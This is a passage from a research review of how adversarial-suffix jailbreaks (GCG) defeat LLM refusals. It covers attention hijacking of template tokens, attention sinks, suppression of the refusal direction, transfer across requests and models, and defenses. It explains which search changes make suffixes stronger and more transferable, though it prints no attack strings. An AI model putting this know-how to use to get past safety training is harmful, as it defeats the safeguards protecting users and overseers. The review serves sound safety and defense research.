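The researchers computed dominance for six kinds of suffix, so GCG's strings can be compared with other text in the same position. This comparison is needed because any text placed right before the template will attract some attention. GCG's suffixes were much more dominant than one would expect of an ordinary addition to a prompt. This specificity is a good sign, but the score measures only how much a suffix contributes, so a string that filled the template tokens with reasons to refuse would also be dominant.

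### Does dominance explain universality?

If the suffix supplies most of what reaches the last template token, replacing one harmful request with another changes little there, so a suffix that works on the first request should also work on the second.

The example vectors show the size of this effect. If one request contributes (1, −1) and another contributes (0.5, 0), adding the suffix's (3, 1) gives totals of (4, 0) and (3.5, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.96. A suffix a tenth as strong gives totals of (1.3, −0.9) and (0.8, 0.1), and the similarity falls to about 0.75. The strong suffix makes the vectors for two different requests point in nearly the same direction where the model begins its answer.

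A successful jailbreak answers the particular request, so information about the request must still reach the answer. The answer tokens can get it directly from the request, because nothing in the attack blocks this. The template tokens may therefore have more to do with whether the model complies than with what it writes about, but this is an inference from the knockouts, and nobody has measured it here.

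Suffixes with higher dominance tended to be more universal. At layer 20 of Gemma2-2B's 26 layers, the correlation was 0.55, so dominance at that layer accounts for about 30% of the variation in universality (0.55 squared). That is respectable for a single measure taken at one layer, but it is not enough to predict reliably which of two suffixes will be more universal.

Several things could account for the rest. The content a suffix adds to the template tokens surely matters as well as the amount, but the score measures only the amount. The requests may differ in how strongly they trigger a refusal. Part of the 0.55 correlation may also reflect how far each search had got, because the collection includes both early and late strings from the runs, and more optimization could raise both dominance and universality. Comparing only the final strings of the 300 runs would remove this possibility.

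Interventions give better evidence of a causal link than the correlation does. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that strengthening the hijacking makes suffixes more universal and that weakening it makes them less effective.

### A repair aimed at the mechanism

Weakening the attack is more interesting, because it tests whether the explanation is useful. The defense works while the model is running and needs no new training. It scales down the largest contributions to the last tokens of the prompt, so that no small set of tokens can supply most of the information the model uses to answer. It has to select contributions by size, because a defender doesn't know in advance which of a user's tokens are an attack.

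The repair reduced the attack success rate on Gemma2 from 60.0% to 9.3%, a factor of about 6.5. On Llama 3.1, the rate after the repair was 23.7%. The paper's text describes the reduction as tenfold, but its table doesn't support that for either model. A tenfold reduction to 23.7% would require a starting rate of 237%. The abstract of the published version claims more cautiously that the repair at least halves the attack's success with minimal loss of usefulness.

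The 60% starting success rate depends on how the researchers sampled prompts for this test, so it does not show how often a typical suffix works. Most of the 1,200 suffixes fail on the great majority of requests, so random pairs of suffixes and requests would start far lower. The sampling is reasonable, because a repair can only be tested on attacks that work. But the meaningful result is the proportion of working attacks that the repair stopped, about 85% on Gemma2, not the 9.3% success rate that remained.

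Unlike a filter for unreadable text, this repair is based on an explanation of how the attack works. If hijacking were only a side effect of successful suffixes, shrinking the dominant contributions should have done little. Some attacks may have survived because their suffixes need only moderate dominance, which would fit with the large share of universality that the score leaves unexplained. An attacker who knew about the repair might be able to find more such suffixes, and a test on fixed suffixes can't rule that out.

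### The request loses what the suffix gains

The attention weights at a token add up to one, so any attention given to the suffix is unavailable to the request. *Attention Slipping* (2025) ran GCG on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench against four models and recorded an attention rate, which tracks how much attention the harmful request receives, across all layers and heads.

The rate fell during optimization in all four models. In Gemma2-9B, the median fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The prompt already contains a suffix at the start, so extra text alone can't explain the drop. The Gemma2-9B result also extends the pattern to a model about three and a half times the size of the one Ben-Tov and colleagues mainly analyzed.

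The drop in attention is weaker evidence about cause. Attention weights do not measure contributions, as the earlier example shows, and the drop happened alongside the rise in attack success, so it is unclear whether one produced the other. The drop is consistent with the hijacking account but does not test it separately.

### Attention sinks and the refusal direction

Attention sinks may help explain why a short string of nonsense attracts so much attention. These are tokens that receive far more attention than their content seems to deserve, even in ordinary text. The usual example is the first token of a text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* describes sinks as crucial for fluent writing and links them to a known failure in which long repetitions of a token disrupt the circuit that produces the sink, and the model's output goes wrong. A common explanation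 for sinks is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to collect must still put its weight somewhere.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that the tokens of adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. When the researchers reduced these tokens' influence, attack success fell by up to 84%, though the typical drop may be much smaller. Amplifying their influence made the attacks more successful. The researchers saw this pattern in several models and with several suffix-based attacks, so it is not specific to GCG.

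The study also connects the sinks to the refusal direction, which the work on hijacking mostly leaves aside. The sink tokens cause small changes along that direction, which add up across layers until the model's running total no longer points towards refusal. Suppose this total starts with a component of 10 along the refusal direction and each of 20 layers subtracts 0.4. Only 2 would remain at the end, but because each change is small, a researcher looking for one responsible layer or head could easily miss the effect.

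Arditi and colleagues found that one suffix almost eliminated the refusal direction at the last token, and that the heads that normally write this direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues showed that the flow from suffix to template is necessary for the attack, but their score doesn't show what that flow carries. Both findings would follow if suffix tokens act as attention sinks and what they add suppresses refusal. It would be useful to know how much of the effect comes from the request losing influence and how much from the suffix suppressing refusal. A harmless sink of equal strength would draw attention from the request without suppressing refusal, so comparing it with the suffix could help separate the two.

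Sinks also make defence harder. If they are crucial for fluency, a defence can't remove them all and has to distinguish a suffix's sinks from those the model needs. Different architectures may also produce sinks through different circuits. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reached this conclusion after tracing GPT-2's sinks to an interaction of three components and noting that models lacking any one of the three still have sinks. A defence that targets how sinks arise in one model family may therefore do nothing in another, while one that targets their effect on the last tokens, as Ben-Tov and colleagues' does, has a better chance of carrying over.

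### What arrives at the last token

Researchers can also measure which concepts become stronger at the last template token when a suffix is present. *From Stories to Features* (2026) does this with a dictionary of directions, each standing for a named concept. It runs a faster variant of GCG on requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench and compares the activations at that token with and without the suffix.

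In every model, the suffixes shifted the activations towards concepts opposed to safety, including generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and gaming a preference model (the model that scores answers during training). The shifts appeared before the model wrote anything, which is consistent with the view that the attack acts mainly at the template tokens. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, even though the jailbreak contains no cipher. This might mean that the model treats a string of noise as encoded text, which would make GCG suffixes similar to the Base64 requests that Wei and colleagues used as their example of mismatched generalization.

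The concept names call for some caution because they come from the researchers' dictionary, which was made to describe safety and so will express most changes in terms of safety. Gibberish optimized to produce harmless sentences would again be a useful control. If those strings also moved Qwen3-8B towards the cipher concept, the shift would be a response to noise and would be weak evidence about refusal.

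Attention may be only the last stage of the process. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, a study of small safety classifiers, found that the adversarial signal forms in early feed-forward layers before attention moves it to other tokens.

### When the string comes before the request

All of this evidence concerns strings that sit right next to the template. Eddoubi and colleagues moved the string to the front, and the attention pattern changed. They ran the GCG search on five open models in two versions, one that placed the optimized tokens after the request and one that placed them before it. Each version used the same 100 AdvBench requests, and GPT-4 judged the answers, counting only those with the highest score for harm:

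| Model | String after the request | String before the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 71% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-7B | 91% | 83% |

A search for an adversarial string can succeed at the front of the prompt about as well as at the end, and neither position is better in every case. A safety evaluation that tries only one position will underestimate how vulnerable a model is.

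They then looked at attention in the successful attacks. For each layer, they averaged the attention weights that the answer's tokens gave to each token of the request and of the optimized string. When the string came last, the later layers attended more to it than to the request, in line with the earlier work. When the string came first, most layers still attended mainly to the request, and the model complied anyway. The string in front did get more attention in the early layers, which explains some of the cases but not all. They report this for Llama-2 and the same trend for the other four models.

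So a jailbreak doesn't always require heavy attention to the adversarial string. Taking over the template tokens seems to be one way a suffix can stop a refusal, and a detector based on attention concentrated on a few odd tokens in the later layers could miss a string that works from the front of the prompt. Eddoubi and colleagues suggest adding measurements of internal mechanisms, such as the refusal direction, to the attention scores.

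The result casts doubt on attention as a sign of the attack, but it doesn't contradict the knockout experiments. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the answer tokens, while Ben-Tov and colleagues cut attention from the template tokens before the answer. A string at the front might still strongly affect those template tokens. The studies also measured different quantities, weights in one and contributions in the other, so a prefix could receive little weight and still contribute a lot.

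Because every token of the request comes after a prefix, the prefix can also change the activations on the request, which a suffix cannot do. The model may therefore attend to the request as usual, even though the prefix has already altered the activations there. That would explain how attention could stay on the request while the attack succeeds, and why the early layers, where such changes would start, give more attention to the prefix.

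A monitor that reads signs of harm from the request's own tokens loses its protection against tampering when the adversarial string comes before the request. It is not yet known whether prefixes alter those signs, but attention knockout could settle the question. A researcher would block the request's tokens from attending to the prefix in one run, and block the template tokens from attending to it in another. If the attack failed in the first run but succeeded in the second, the prefix would be working by changing how the model processes the request.

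## Which suffixes work on other requests and other models

The evidence on hijacking and on the refusal direction comes from studies that examine the internals of one small model at a time. An easier way to test whether models fail alike is to check whether a suffix that works on one also works on another. It should transfer if it exploits a flaw that both models share, but not if it exploits a quirk of the first. Researchers can run this test without access to the second model's weights.

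*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) made a version of this argument before chat models were common. Its triggers are strings that cause a chosen error on any input, so their success has to reflect some general pattern that the model has learnt. The paper used some of them to confirm that models trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for teaching models which statements follow from which, had learnt biases from that collection.

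Inferring a shared flaw from transfer is riskier with chat models, because a suffix can work on two of them even if their safety training has no flaw in common. The second model may have been trained on the first one's answers, as Vicuna was on ChatGPT's. Or it may refuse so weakly that almost any odd text after the request gets it to comply. Researchers also disagree about how often suffixes transfer.

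### Why the published figures disagree

Zou and colleagues called their attacks transferable in the title of the GCG paper. Their best single suffix from Vicuna got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer about a third of requests, but Claude 2 answered none. Nicholas Meade and two co-authors replied in 2024 with *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) cite Meade's paper as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially to models that developers trained on human preferences or otherwise worked hard to make safe.

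Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite view in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. For each model, they ran GCG separately on 50 AdvBench requests and tried each of the 50 resulting suffixes on every request, using Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers. On Llama-2, a suffix worked on the request it was optimized for 34% of the time, but the best suffix worked on 88% of the 50 requests. (The abstract of an earlier version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, gives 92%.) On Llama-3, the two figures were 2% and 18%.

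Huang and colleagues picked the best suffix on the same 50 requests they scored it on, which inflates its score. If all 50 suffixes really worked on 40% of requests, their scores would still vary by chance, by roughly seven points either way, and the highest would be around 56%. Luck alone is unlikely to produce the best suffix's score of 88%, so a few suffixes, fewer than one in ten by their estimate, must be much better than the rest.

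More surprisingly, an average suffix worked better across all 50 requests than on the one request it was optimized for. This is partly because GCG's results vary a lot from run to run. The choice of request also matters, since some requests reliably produced stronger suffixes than others over ten restarts. The loss may also guide the search poorly, so a search that directly targets one request may get stuck where a search on a different request would not.

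Two groups could run the same search on the same model and disagree about how universal the suffixes are, because one reports the typical suffix and the other reports the best of 50. The best suffix is the one an attacker cares about, but it would mislead someone trying to understand the typical one.

Huang and colleagues suspect that their universal suffixes switch off refusal in general instead of forcing the model to begin its answer in a particular way. When they added a term to the search score to suppress the refusal direction, the suffixes transferred much better, including to commercial models. Unlike Cakar and colleagues, they kept a target answer in the score.

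Transfer depends as much on the model under attack as on the suffix. With plain GCG, the best suffixes from other models worked on 82% to 94% of requests to Vicuna and two versions of Mistral, but transfer to Llama-2 and Llama-3 stayed fairly low. Plain GCG suffixes from Llama-3 worked on 20% of requests to GPT-3.5, 2% of those to GPT-4o and none of those to GPT-4. The GPT-4 result is far below Zou and colleagues' result for the same model. The two studies differ in source model, requests and judge, and GCG barely worked on Llama-3 itself, so there was little success to transfer.

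The figures can also depend heavily on how a study counts successes. Angell and colleagues found that weak judges greatly inflate transfer rates. Their own count is strict about content, but they sample ten answers per prompt and score the prompt by the most harmful one. Under this rule, a prompt that gets a harmful answer 10% of the time would succeed about 65% of the time.

### The same requests on five models

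Eddoubi and colleagues held more of these choices fixed. They optimized strings on each of five open models and tested them on the other four, using one judge and one set of 100 requests. The table covers strings optimized to come after the request. The main number counts successes in that position, and the number in parentheses also includes successes with the string moved to the front of the prompt.

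| Optimized on | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11% (12%) | 0% (0%) | 33% (39%) | 0% (0%) | 25% (61%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% (27%) | 45% (46%) | 34% (43%) | 0% (0%) | 15% (52%) |
| Mistral-7B | 11% (13%) | 1% (1%) | 94% (94%) | 0% (0%) | 19% (63%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% (25%) | 4% (5%) | 44% (59%) | 40% (41%) | 24% (73%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 10% (12%) | 1% (1%) | 34% (44%) | 0% (0%) | 91% (97%) |

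No suffix optimized on another model worked on Llama-2. Strings optimized for the front of the prompt succeeded once in 100 attempts when they came from DeepSeek, and never when they came from the others. Zero successes in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but that is far below the 40% that GCG reached by attacking Llama-2 directly. Transfer would therefore seem absent in a test on Llama-2 alone and common in a test on Mistral alone.

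The Vicuna results look suspicious because every suffix from another model succeeded at least twice as often when moved to the front, where the search had never tried it. Vicuna's refusals are probably easy to disturb, since a precise exploit would be unlikely to work better in a position it wasn't optimized for. Eddoubi and colleagues give no figures for the requests without any string, so some of the successes may be requests that Vicuna would have answered anyway.

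Suffixes from Llama-2 did best or nearly best on every other model, but no suffix from another model worked on Llama-2. Suffixes should transfer equally well in both directions between models with exactly the same flaw. The asymmetry could arise if the models have similar flaws but differ in how much a suffix must weaken refusal to succeed. Suppose a suffix must weaken refusal by 5 units to work on Llama-2 but by only 2 on Mistral. A suffix that weakens it by 5 on both models would work on both, while one found by searching on Mistral might weaken it by only 3 and fail on Llama-2. Testing this explanation requires measuring how far each suffix moves a model away from refusal.

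### How far a suffix moves the model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made these measurements on a large scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, they ran GCG 100 times with different random seeds on each of Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not optimized for, so the 10,000 suffixes per model gave 990,000 pairs of suffix and request. Llama-3 70B judged the answers, and a research assistant agreed with 98.65% of the 2,000 verdicts they checked.

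They measured each suffix's effect on the activation at the end of the user's message, in the layer that supplies the refusal direction. Let $v$ be that direction, $a^{\text{base}}$ the activation for the request alone, and $a^{\text{suffix}}$ the activation for the request with the suffix. The suffix push is the drop along the refusal direction:

$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = a^{\text{base}} \cdot v \;-\; a^{\text{suffix}} \cdot v$$

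The orthogonal shift is the size of the movement at right angles to the refusal direction. If $p(a)$ is the part of an activation that lies along $v$, then

$$\delta^{\perp} = \big\lVert \big(a^{\text{suffix}} - p(a^{\text{suffix}})\big) - \big(a^{\text{base}} - p(a^{\text{base}})\big) \big\rVert$$

Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activation from (3, 1) to (0.5, 2). The first coordinate falls by 2.5, which is the push, and the second rises by 1, which is the orthogonal shift. Ball and colleagues call the request's starting point along the refusal direction, here 3, its refusal connectivity.

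Before fitting any statistics, they compared the three most successful and three least successful suffixes on each model. The most successful suffixes substantially reduced how closely the activation aligned with the refusal direction, while the least successful barely changed it. Arditi and colleagues had seen this drop with only one suffix. The comparison found it in four models, where it distinguished suffixes that transfer from those that don't.

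Ball and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds that a suffix works on a request from a weighted sum of the features. It also gives each request and each suffix its own baseline, since some requests are easier to jailbreak than others regardless of the suffix. The features are standardized, so each coefficient in the table is the change in log-odds when that feature rises by one standard deviation.

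| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by the features | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The push has a statistically clear effect in every model, and the largest effect of any predictor in all but Vicuna. On Qwen, the fitted model gives a suffix and request that are average in every respect about a 3% chance of success, and a push one standard deviation above average raises it to 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same change raises the chance from 0.14% to 0.4%, so a suffix with a fairly strong push still almost always fails.

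The last row counts only what the three features and their interactions explain. Including the separate baselines for requests and suffixes raises the figure to between 66% and 87%. Most of what determines success on Llama 3.2 therefore comes from properties of particular requests and suffixes that none of the features capture.

Refusal connectivity behaves strangely at first. On its own it predicts success only in Vicuna, yet alongside the other features it has a strong negative effect in three of the four models. The definitions suggest why. The push is the starting point minus the end point, so a request that starts further along the refusal direction has more room to fall. Now suppose that only the end point matters, and that each unit of it lowers the log-odds by $c$. Then

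$$-c \cdot \text{end} = -c \cdot (\text{start} - \text{push}) = -c \cdot \text{start} + c \cdot \text{push}$$

A simpler reading of the results is that a suffix works when it leaves the activation far enough from refusal. This would give a negative coefficient for the starting point and a positive one for the push, as the regression found. Vicuna's requests also vary most in where they start, so the starting point's coefficient per standard deviation should be largest there, and it is. Ball and colleagues don't report a regression on the end point alone, which would test this reading.

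Vicuna's coefficient may also be large because the regression keeps all 100 requests, including some that Vicuna answers without a suffix. Those requests probably start low on the refusal direction, and they count as successes for nearly every suffix.

The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. Taken alone, a larger shift is associated with more success in all four models, but once the regression includes the push, the shift's coefficient becomes negative in Vicuna and Llama-2. A suffix that changes an activation strongly tends to move it in many directions at once, so the association seen with the shift alone probably reflects the effect of the push. On Qwen, two of the shift's interactions with other features are larger than its own coefficient, so a single number is even less meaningful as a measure of its effect.

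### Similar requests

Suffixes don't seem to exploit much about the content of a request, because the similarity between two requests barely predicts whether a suffix for one will work on the other. Ball and colleagues measured similarity in two ways, using the attacked model's own activations and using a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. Suffixes transferred slightly better between similar requests on all four models, but similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and close to nothing on Vicuna.

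The result is consistent with the idea that a successful suffix acts on refusal itself, whatever the topic, and with Ben-Tov and colleagues' account of hijacking. But every request in the test is a harmful question from one benchmark, so even the least similar pairs have much in common. The test can't show whether these suffixes would have the same effect on other kinds of requests, such as one that appears in a long document and that the model refuses for privacy reasons.

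### Between two models

To test transfer across models, Ball and colleagues used only Qwen and Llama 3.2, with far fewer pairs, 9,900 in each direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen reasonably often, and the same features predicted which ones did. Success was more likely with a stronger push (coefficient 1.34) and less likely with higher refusal connectivity (−1.26), and the features explained 35% of the variation. This is the best evidence so far that suffixes that transfer between models still work by acting on refusal in the second model.

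In the other direction, no feature predicted which suffixes from Qwen would work on Llama 3.2, and the features explained 4% of the variation. Almost no suffix succeeded, so the regression had hardly any successes to fit. The null result therefore isn't evidence that push stops mattering on Llama 3.2, where it does predict transfer between requests. As in the five-model comparison, suffixes from the model that is harder to attack transferred better.

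Preference training alone doesn't explain the difference, though the dispute over universal triggers suggests it might. Of the four models Ball and colleagues tested, Vicuna had no preference training and Llama-2 and Llama 3.2 did, which fits that explanation. But Qwen had it too, and suffixes transferred between requests more often on Qwen than on any of the others.

### Using the features to change the outcome

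A correlation across 990,000 pairs could still come from something else that strong suffixes have in common, so Ball and colleagues tested whether changing the features would change transfer. They had Vicuna reword each request ten times and checked whether the versions that pointed less along the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak. They were slightly easier, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which account for less than 1% and about 3% of the variation. The instructions also allowed Vicuna to put the request into a hypothetical scenario, a well-known jailbreak, so some rewordings may have worked for that reason.

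The researchers also added a reward for the push to GCG's score and repeated the search on Llama 3.2 with 20 requests. The share of suffix-request pairs that succeeded rose from 1.4% (552 of 40,000) to 2.1% (855 of 40,000). A reward for the orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% (29 of 2,000) to 2.65% (53 of 2,000). Both results come from the best of six reward strengths, and the pairs share the same 20 requests, so the gains are less certain than the counts suggest.

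Making either reward too strong lowered success below that of ordinary GCG, which suggests that the push is not all that matters. One explanation is that a search focused on the push neglects the agreeable opening, so the model neither refuses nor answers. Cakar and colleagues had a similar problem when they dropped the opening from the score.

The push predicts transfer well but has only a weak effect on it, at least on the one small model where Ball and colleagues tried to increase the push. Huang and colleagues got much larger improvements on Llama-3 with a related change to the search, although they also replaced GCG's stock opening with the answer the model itself gives once its refusal direction is removed. The size of the effect may depend on details of the search that have little to do with how safety training fails.

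### Similar models

Angell and colleagues studied whether jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent ordinary text in similar ways. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Most of their evidence concerns jailbreaks in general, because their prompts combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests. They tested optimized suffixes only in a separate, smaller experiment.

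Activations from different models aren't directly comparable, because the lists of numbers have different lengths and the positions in them have no fixed meaning. So Angell and colleagues compared neighbourhoods. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and, for each prompt, found the 100 others whose activations lay closest. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of neighbour links in two models, the similarity is the share of links that both contain:

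$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

Suppose each prompt has two neighbours, and a question about bread is closest to questions about cake and pizza in one model and to questions about cake and soup in the other. Only the cake question appears in both pairs, out of three different neighbours, so the similarity for the bread question is one third.

They used the average score of a prompt's ten answers on one model to predict whether the prompt would succeed on another. They measured how well this worked with AUROC, which here is the chance that a prompt that succeeds on the second model scored higher on the first than a prompt that fails on the second. No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. High similarity therefore seems to be sufficient but not necessary for the prediction to work.

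AUROC is a weaker measure of transfer than it first appears because it depends only on the order of the prompts. If one model answered 60% of them and the other only the strongest 1%, the score could still be perfect, although hardly any jailbreaks would have transferred. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions of transfer for every pair of models, which hides the asymmetry between models that are harder and easier to jailbreak.

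They found a tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and take this as a sign that it strengthens with scale. Only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six are successive 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Models from one family share much of their training data and methods, so these few related models may account for much of the tighter relationship. They also chose the layer that predicted transfer best, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would have on a layer picked beforehand.

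In their other experiment, they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, which made the two models more similar and made jailbreaks transfer better between them. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of existing models, since the imitating model was never trained on the other model's answers to harmful requests. But imitation changes a model's style and its usual way of opening an answer as well as the layout of its activations, and GCG works by steering that opening.

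Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, and that poor generalization of safety training can't fully explain them. But the evidence fits both explanations. If two models represent text alike and their developers teach them to refuse similar requests, their safety training should fail to generalize in similar places, which would produce the same transfer of jailbreaks between them.

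### A shared direction without a shared string

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models have something in common. It maps the refusal direction itself from one model into the activations of another and removes it there. In three pairs of models, whichever model the direction came from, this raised the rate of unsafe answers much as removing the second model's own direction did. The hardest case was a transfer from Mamba, which has no attention heads, to Mistral, which has them. Mistral answered 60% of harmful requests with the mapped direction removed, against 27% with a random direction removed as a control. Between 77% and 100% of the answers were coherent, so the models were mostly giving real answers.

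Two models with very different designs can therefore organize refusal in corresponding ways. But the researchers had to translate the direction from one model's activations to the other's, which can't be done with a suffix. Both models receive the same tokens, and each computes its own activations from them, which may or may not point away from refusal. A suffix can fail to transfer even between models that share a refusal mechanism, so the near-zero transfer rates to Llama-2 are not evidence against a shared mechanism.

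The version of Vicuna that Eddoubi and colleagues used is a fine-tuned Llama-2, so the two chat models have the same pretraining and differ in what came after it. None of the suffixes from Vicuna worked on Llama-2. Suffixes from Llama-2 worked on Vicuna 24% of the time, about as often as those from DeepSeek, which was pretrained separately. Shared pretraining didn't visibly help suffixes transfer in either direction, but the strength of the target's refusals seems to have mattered a great deal.

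A more informative test would take a suffix that fails on the second model and measure its push there. If the push were large and the model refused anyway, the two models would differ in how refusal works. If the push were small, the suffix would have failed before it reached the part the models may share, so we could not tell from its failure whether they share a flaw.

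## Whether optimized and hand-written jailbreaks exploit the same weakness

Knowing whether different attacks exploit the same weakness in a model is as important as knowing whether one attack exploits the same weakness in two models, because people rarely jailbreak chatbots with random-looking strings. They write cover stories, invent personas or hide a request in a puzzle. If those prompts prevent refusals in some other way, the research on optimized suffixes describes a real flaw that has little to do with how people usually jailbreak models.

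### Correcting one attack with a vector from another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 25 types of jailbreak, GCG suffixes among them, on 352 requests and four older open chat models. The paper first circulated in 2024. (Sarah Ball later led the large study of which suffixes transfer, with other co-authors.)

For each type of jailbreak $j$, they computed a jailbreak vector. This is the average change in activation when the jailbreak is applied to a request:

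$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big(a(x_j) - a(x)\big)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for the plain request and $a(x_j)$ is the activation for the same request in its jailbroken form. Subtracting $v_j$ while the model answers should undo the effect of jailbreak $j$. Subtracting it when the prompt uses a different jailbreak tests whether the two exploit the same weakness.

The vector from GCG suffixes cut the success rate of the other jailbreak types to 0% on three of the four models. A random vector left between 57% and 71% of the attacks working, so arbitrary disturbance of the activations doesn't explain the effect. Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism.

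The experiment doesn't quite support this conclusion. Subtracting a jailbreak vector probably pushes the model back towards refusal, and a strong enough push would stop any jailbreak, however it worked. So the result shows that one correction can override many attacks, but not whether the attacks all act on the thing being corrected.

The similarity between the vectors is more direct evidence. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas two random vectors with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero. But at a similarity of 0.5, only a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other, so most of each jailbreak's effect on the activations is not shared. Some of the overlap may also come simply from adding text, since most jailbreaks make a request much longer. Vectors computed from harmless additions of similar length would show how much of the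 overlap has this cause.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks might share the mechanism of making a request look less harmful to the model. They report that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce the model's perception of harm. However, the size of the reduction had no clear link to how often a jailbreak succeeded, and they describe their study as correlational. These mixed results fit the finding of Zhao, Huang and colleagues that persuasive rewording can lower the harmfulness score while suffixes mostly leave it high.

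### Predicting the success of an unfamiliar attack

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) found that classifiers trained to recognize successful attacks of some types mostly failed to recognize successful attacks of other types. If jailbreaks shared a mechanism, the classifiers should have recognized those too.

One study applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. Including the plain requests, this made 10,800 prompts, which were given to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The methods included a GCG suffix and a prompt from the version of AutoDAN that starts from hand-written jailbreaks. HarmBench's classifier judged the answers. Most methods did badly, with a median success rate between 2% and 26% depending on the model. On every model, the most successful method was a hand-written one.

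Kirch and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether a jailbreak would work. The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. On attack types seen in training, they were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two. To test unfamiliar attacks, Kirch and colleagues held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better only on the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

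Kirch and colleagues take this as a sign that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the probes learnt to identify the attack method. Suppose one method works 90% of the time and another 10%. A probe that can only tell the two apart will predict the outcome correctly 90% of the time without having learnt why either one works. On a third method, it can only go by resemblance to the first two, and it could easily do worse than chance. Balancing the training data between successes and failures, as the researchers did, doesn't prevent this unless the balance holds within each method.

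They acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect, and one of their experiments suggests they do. When they shifted a model's activations in the direction that a probe associated with jailbreak success, the model complied considerably more often with harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. A shift in the opposite direction made it refuse more. Something the probe had learnt from a mixture of attacks therefore affects compliance in general, even though the probe as a whole predicts poorly on a new attack.

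The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. A correction that pushes the model towards refusal doesn't need any information about how the attack worked. A probe has to separate the signs of success from everything else that varies between prompts. If different attacks all weaken refusal, the correction should transfer between them, even though the probe may still pick up on other differences between the attacks. A sharper test would predict success on all 35 methods using only each prompt's position along the refusal direction. The later study of transfer did something similar, but only with suffixes.

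### Shared components and a private one

*JailbreakLens* (2024) examined individual components of the model instead of whole activations. It compared seven jailbreak strategies on four models and found that every strategy strengthened the components that favour an affirmative answer and weakened those that produce a refusal, though each also had distinctive characteristics. The same group continued the work with He, Wang and colleagues in *JailbreakScope* (2026), arguing that earlier studies had not examined diverse kinds of jailbreak.

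Some similarity between optimized and hand-written jailbreaks is guaranteed, because whenever a model complies with a request, whatever produces compliance must have outweighed whatever produces refusal. The similarity is informative if the same few components change each time. The 2024 paper does report a strong and consistent correlation, across methods and models, between changes in the key components and the shift of the activations towards those of safe requests.

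Some models refuse a harmful request but answer it when someone changes its grammatical tense, for instance by asking how people used to do something. *ASGuard* (2025) traced this weakness to particular attention heads in three open models. Rescaling the output of those heads, combined with further training, reduced the attack's success rate from 42% to 8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 51% to 8% on Qwen2.5-7B.

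A suffix doesn't change the request's tense, so these heads presumably play no special part in its success, though the same repair would have to be tested against suffixes to confirm this. It seems that attacks can first affect different parts of the model's computation, even if they end up suppressing the same refusal.

### A hand-written jailbreak traced word by word

These comparisons all average over many prompts, so they can't show the order of events. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) followed a single hand-written jailbreak through Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

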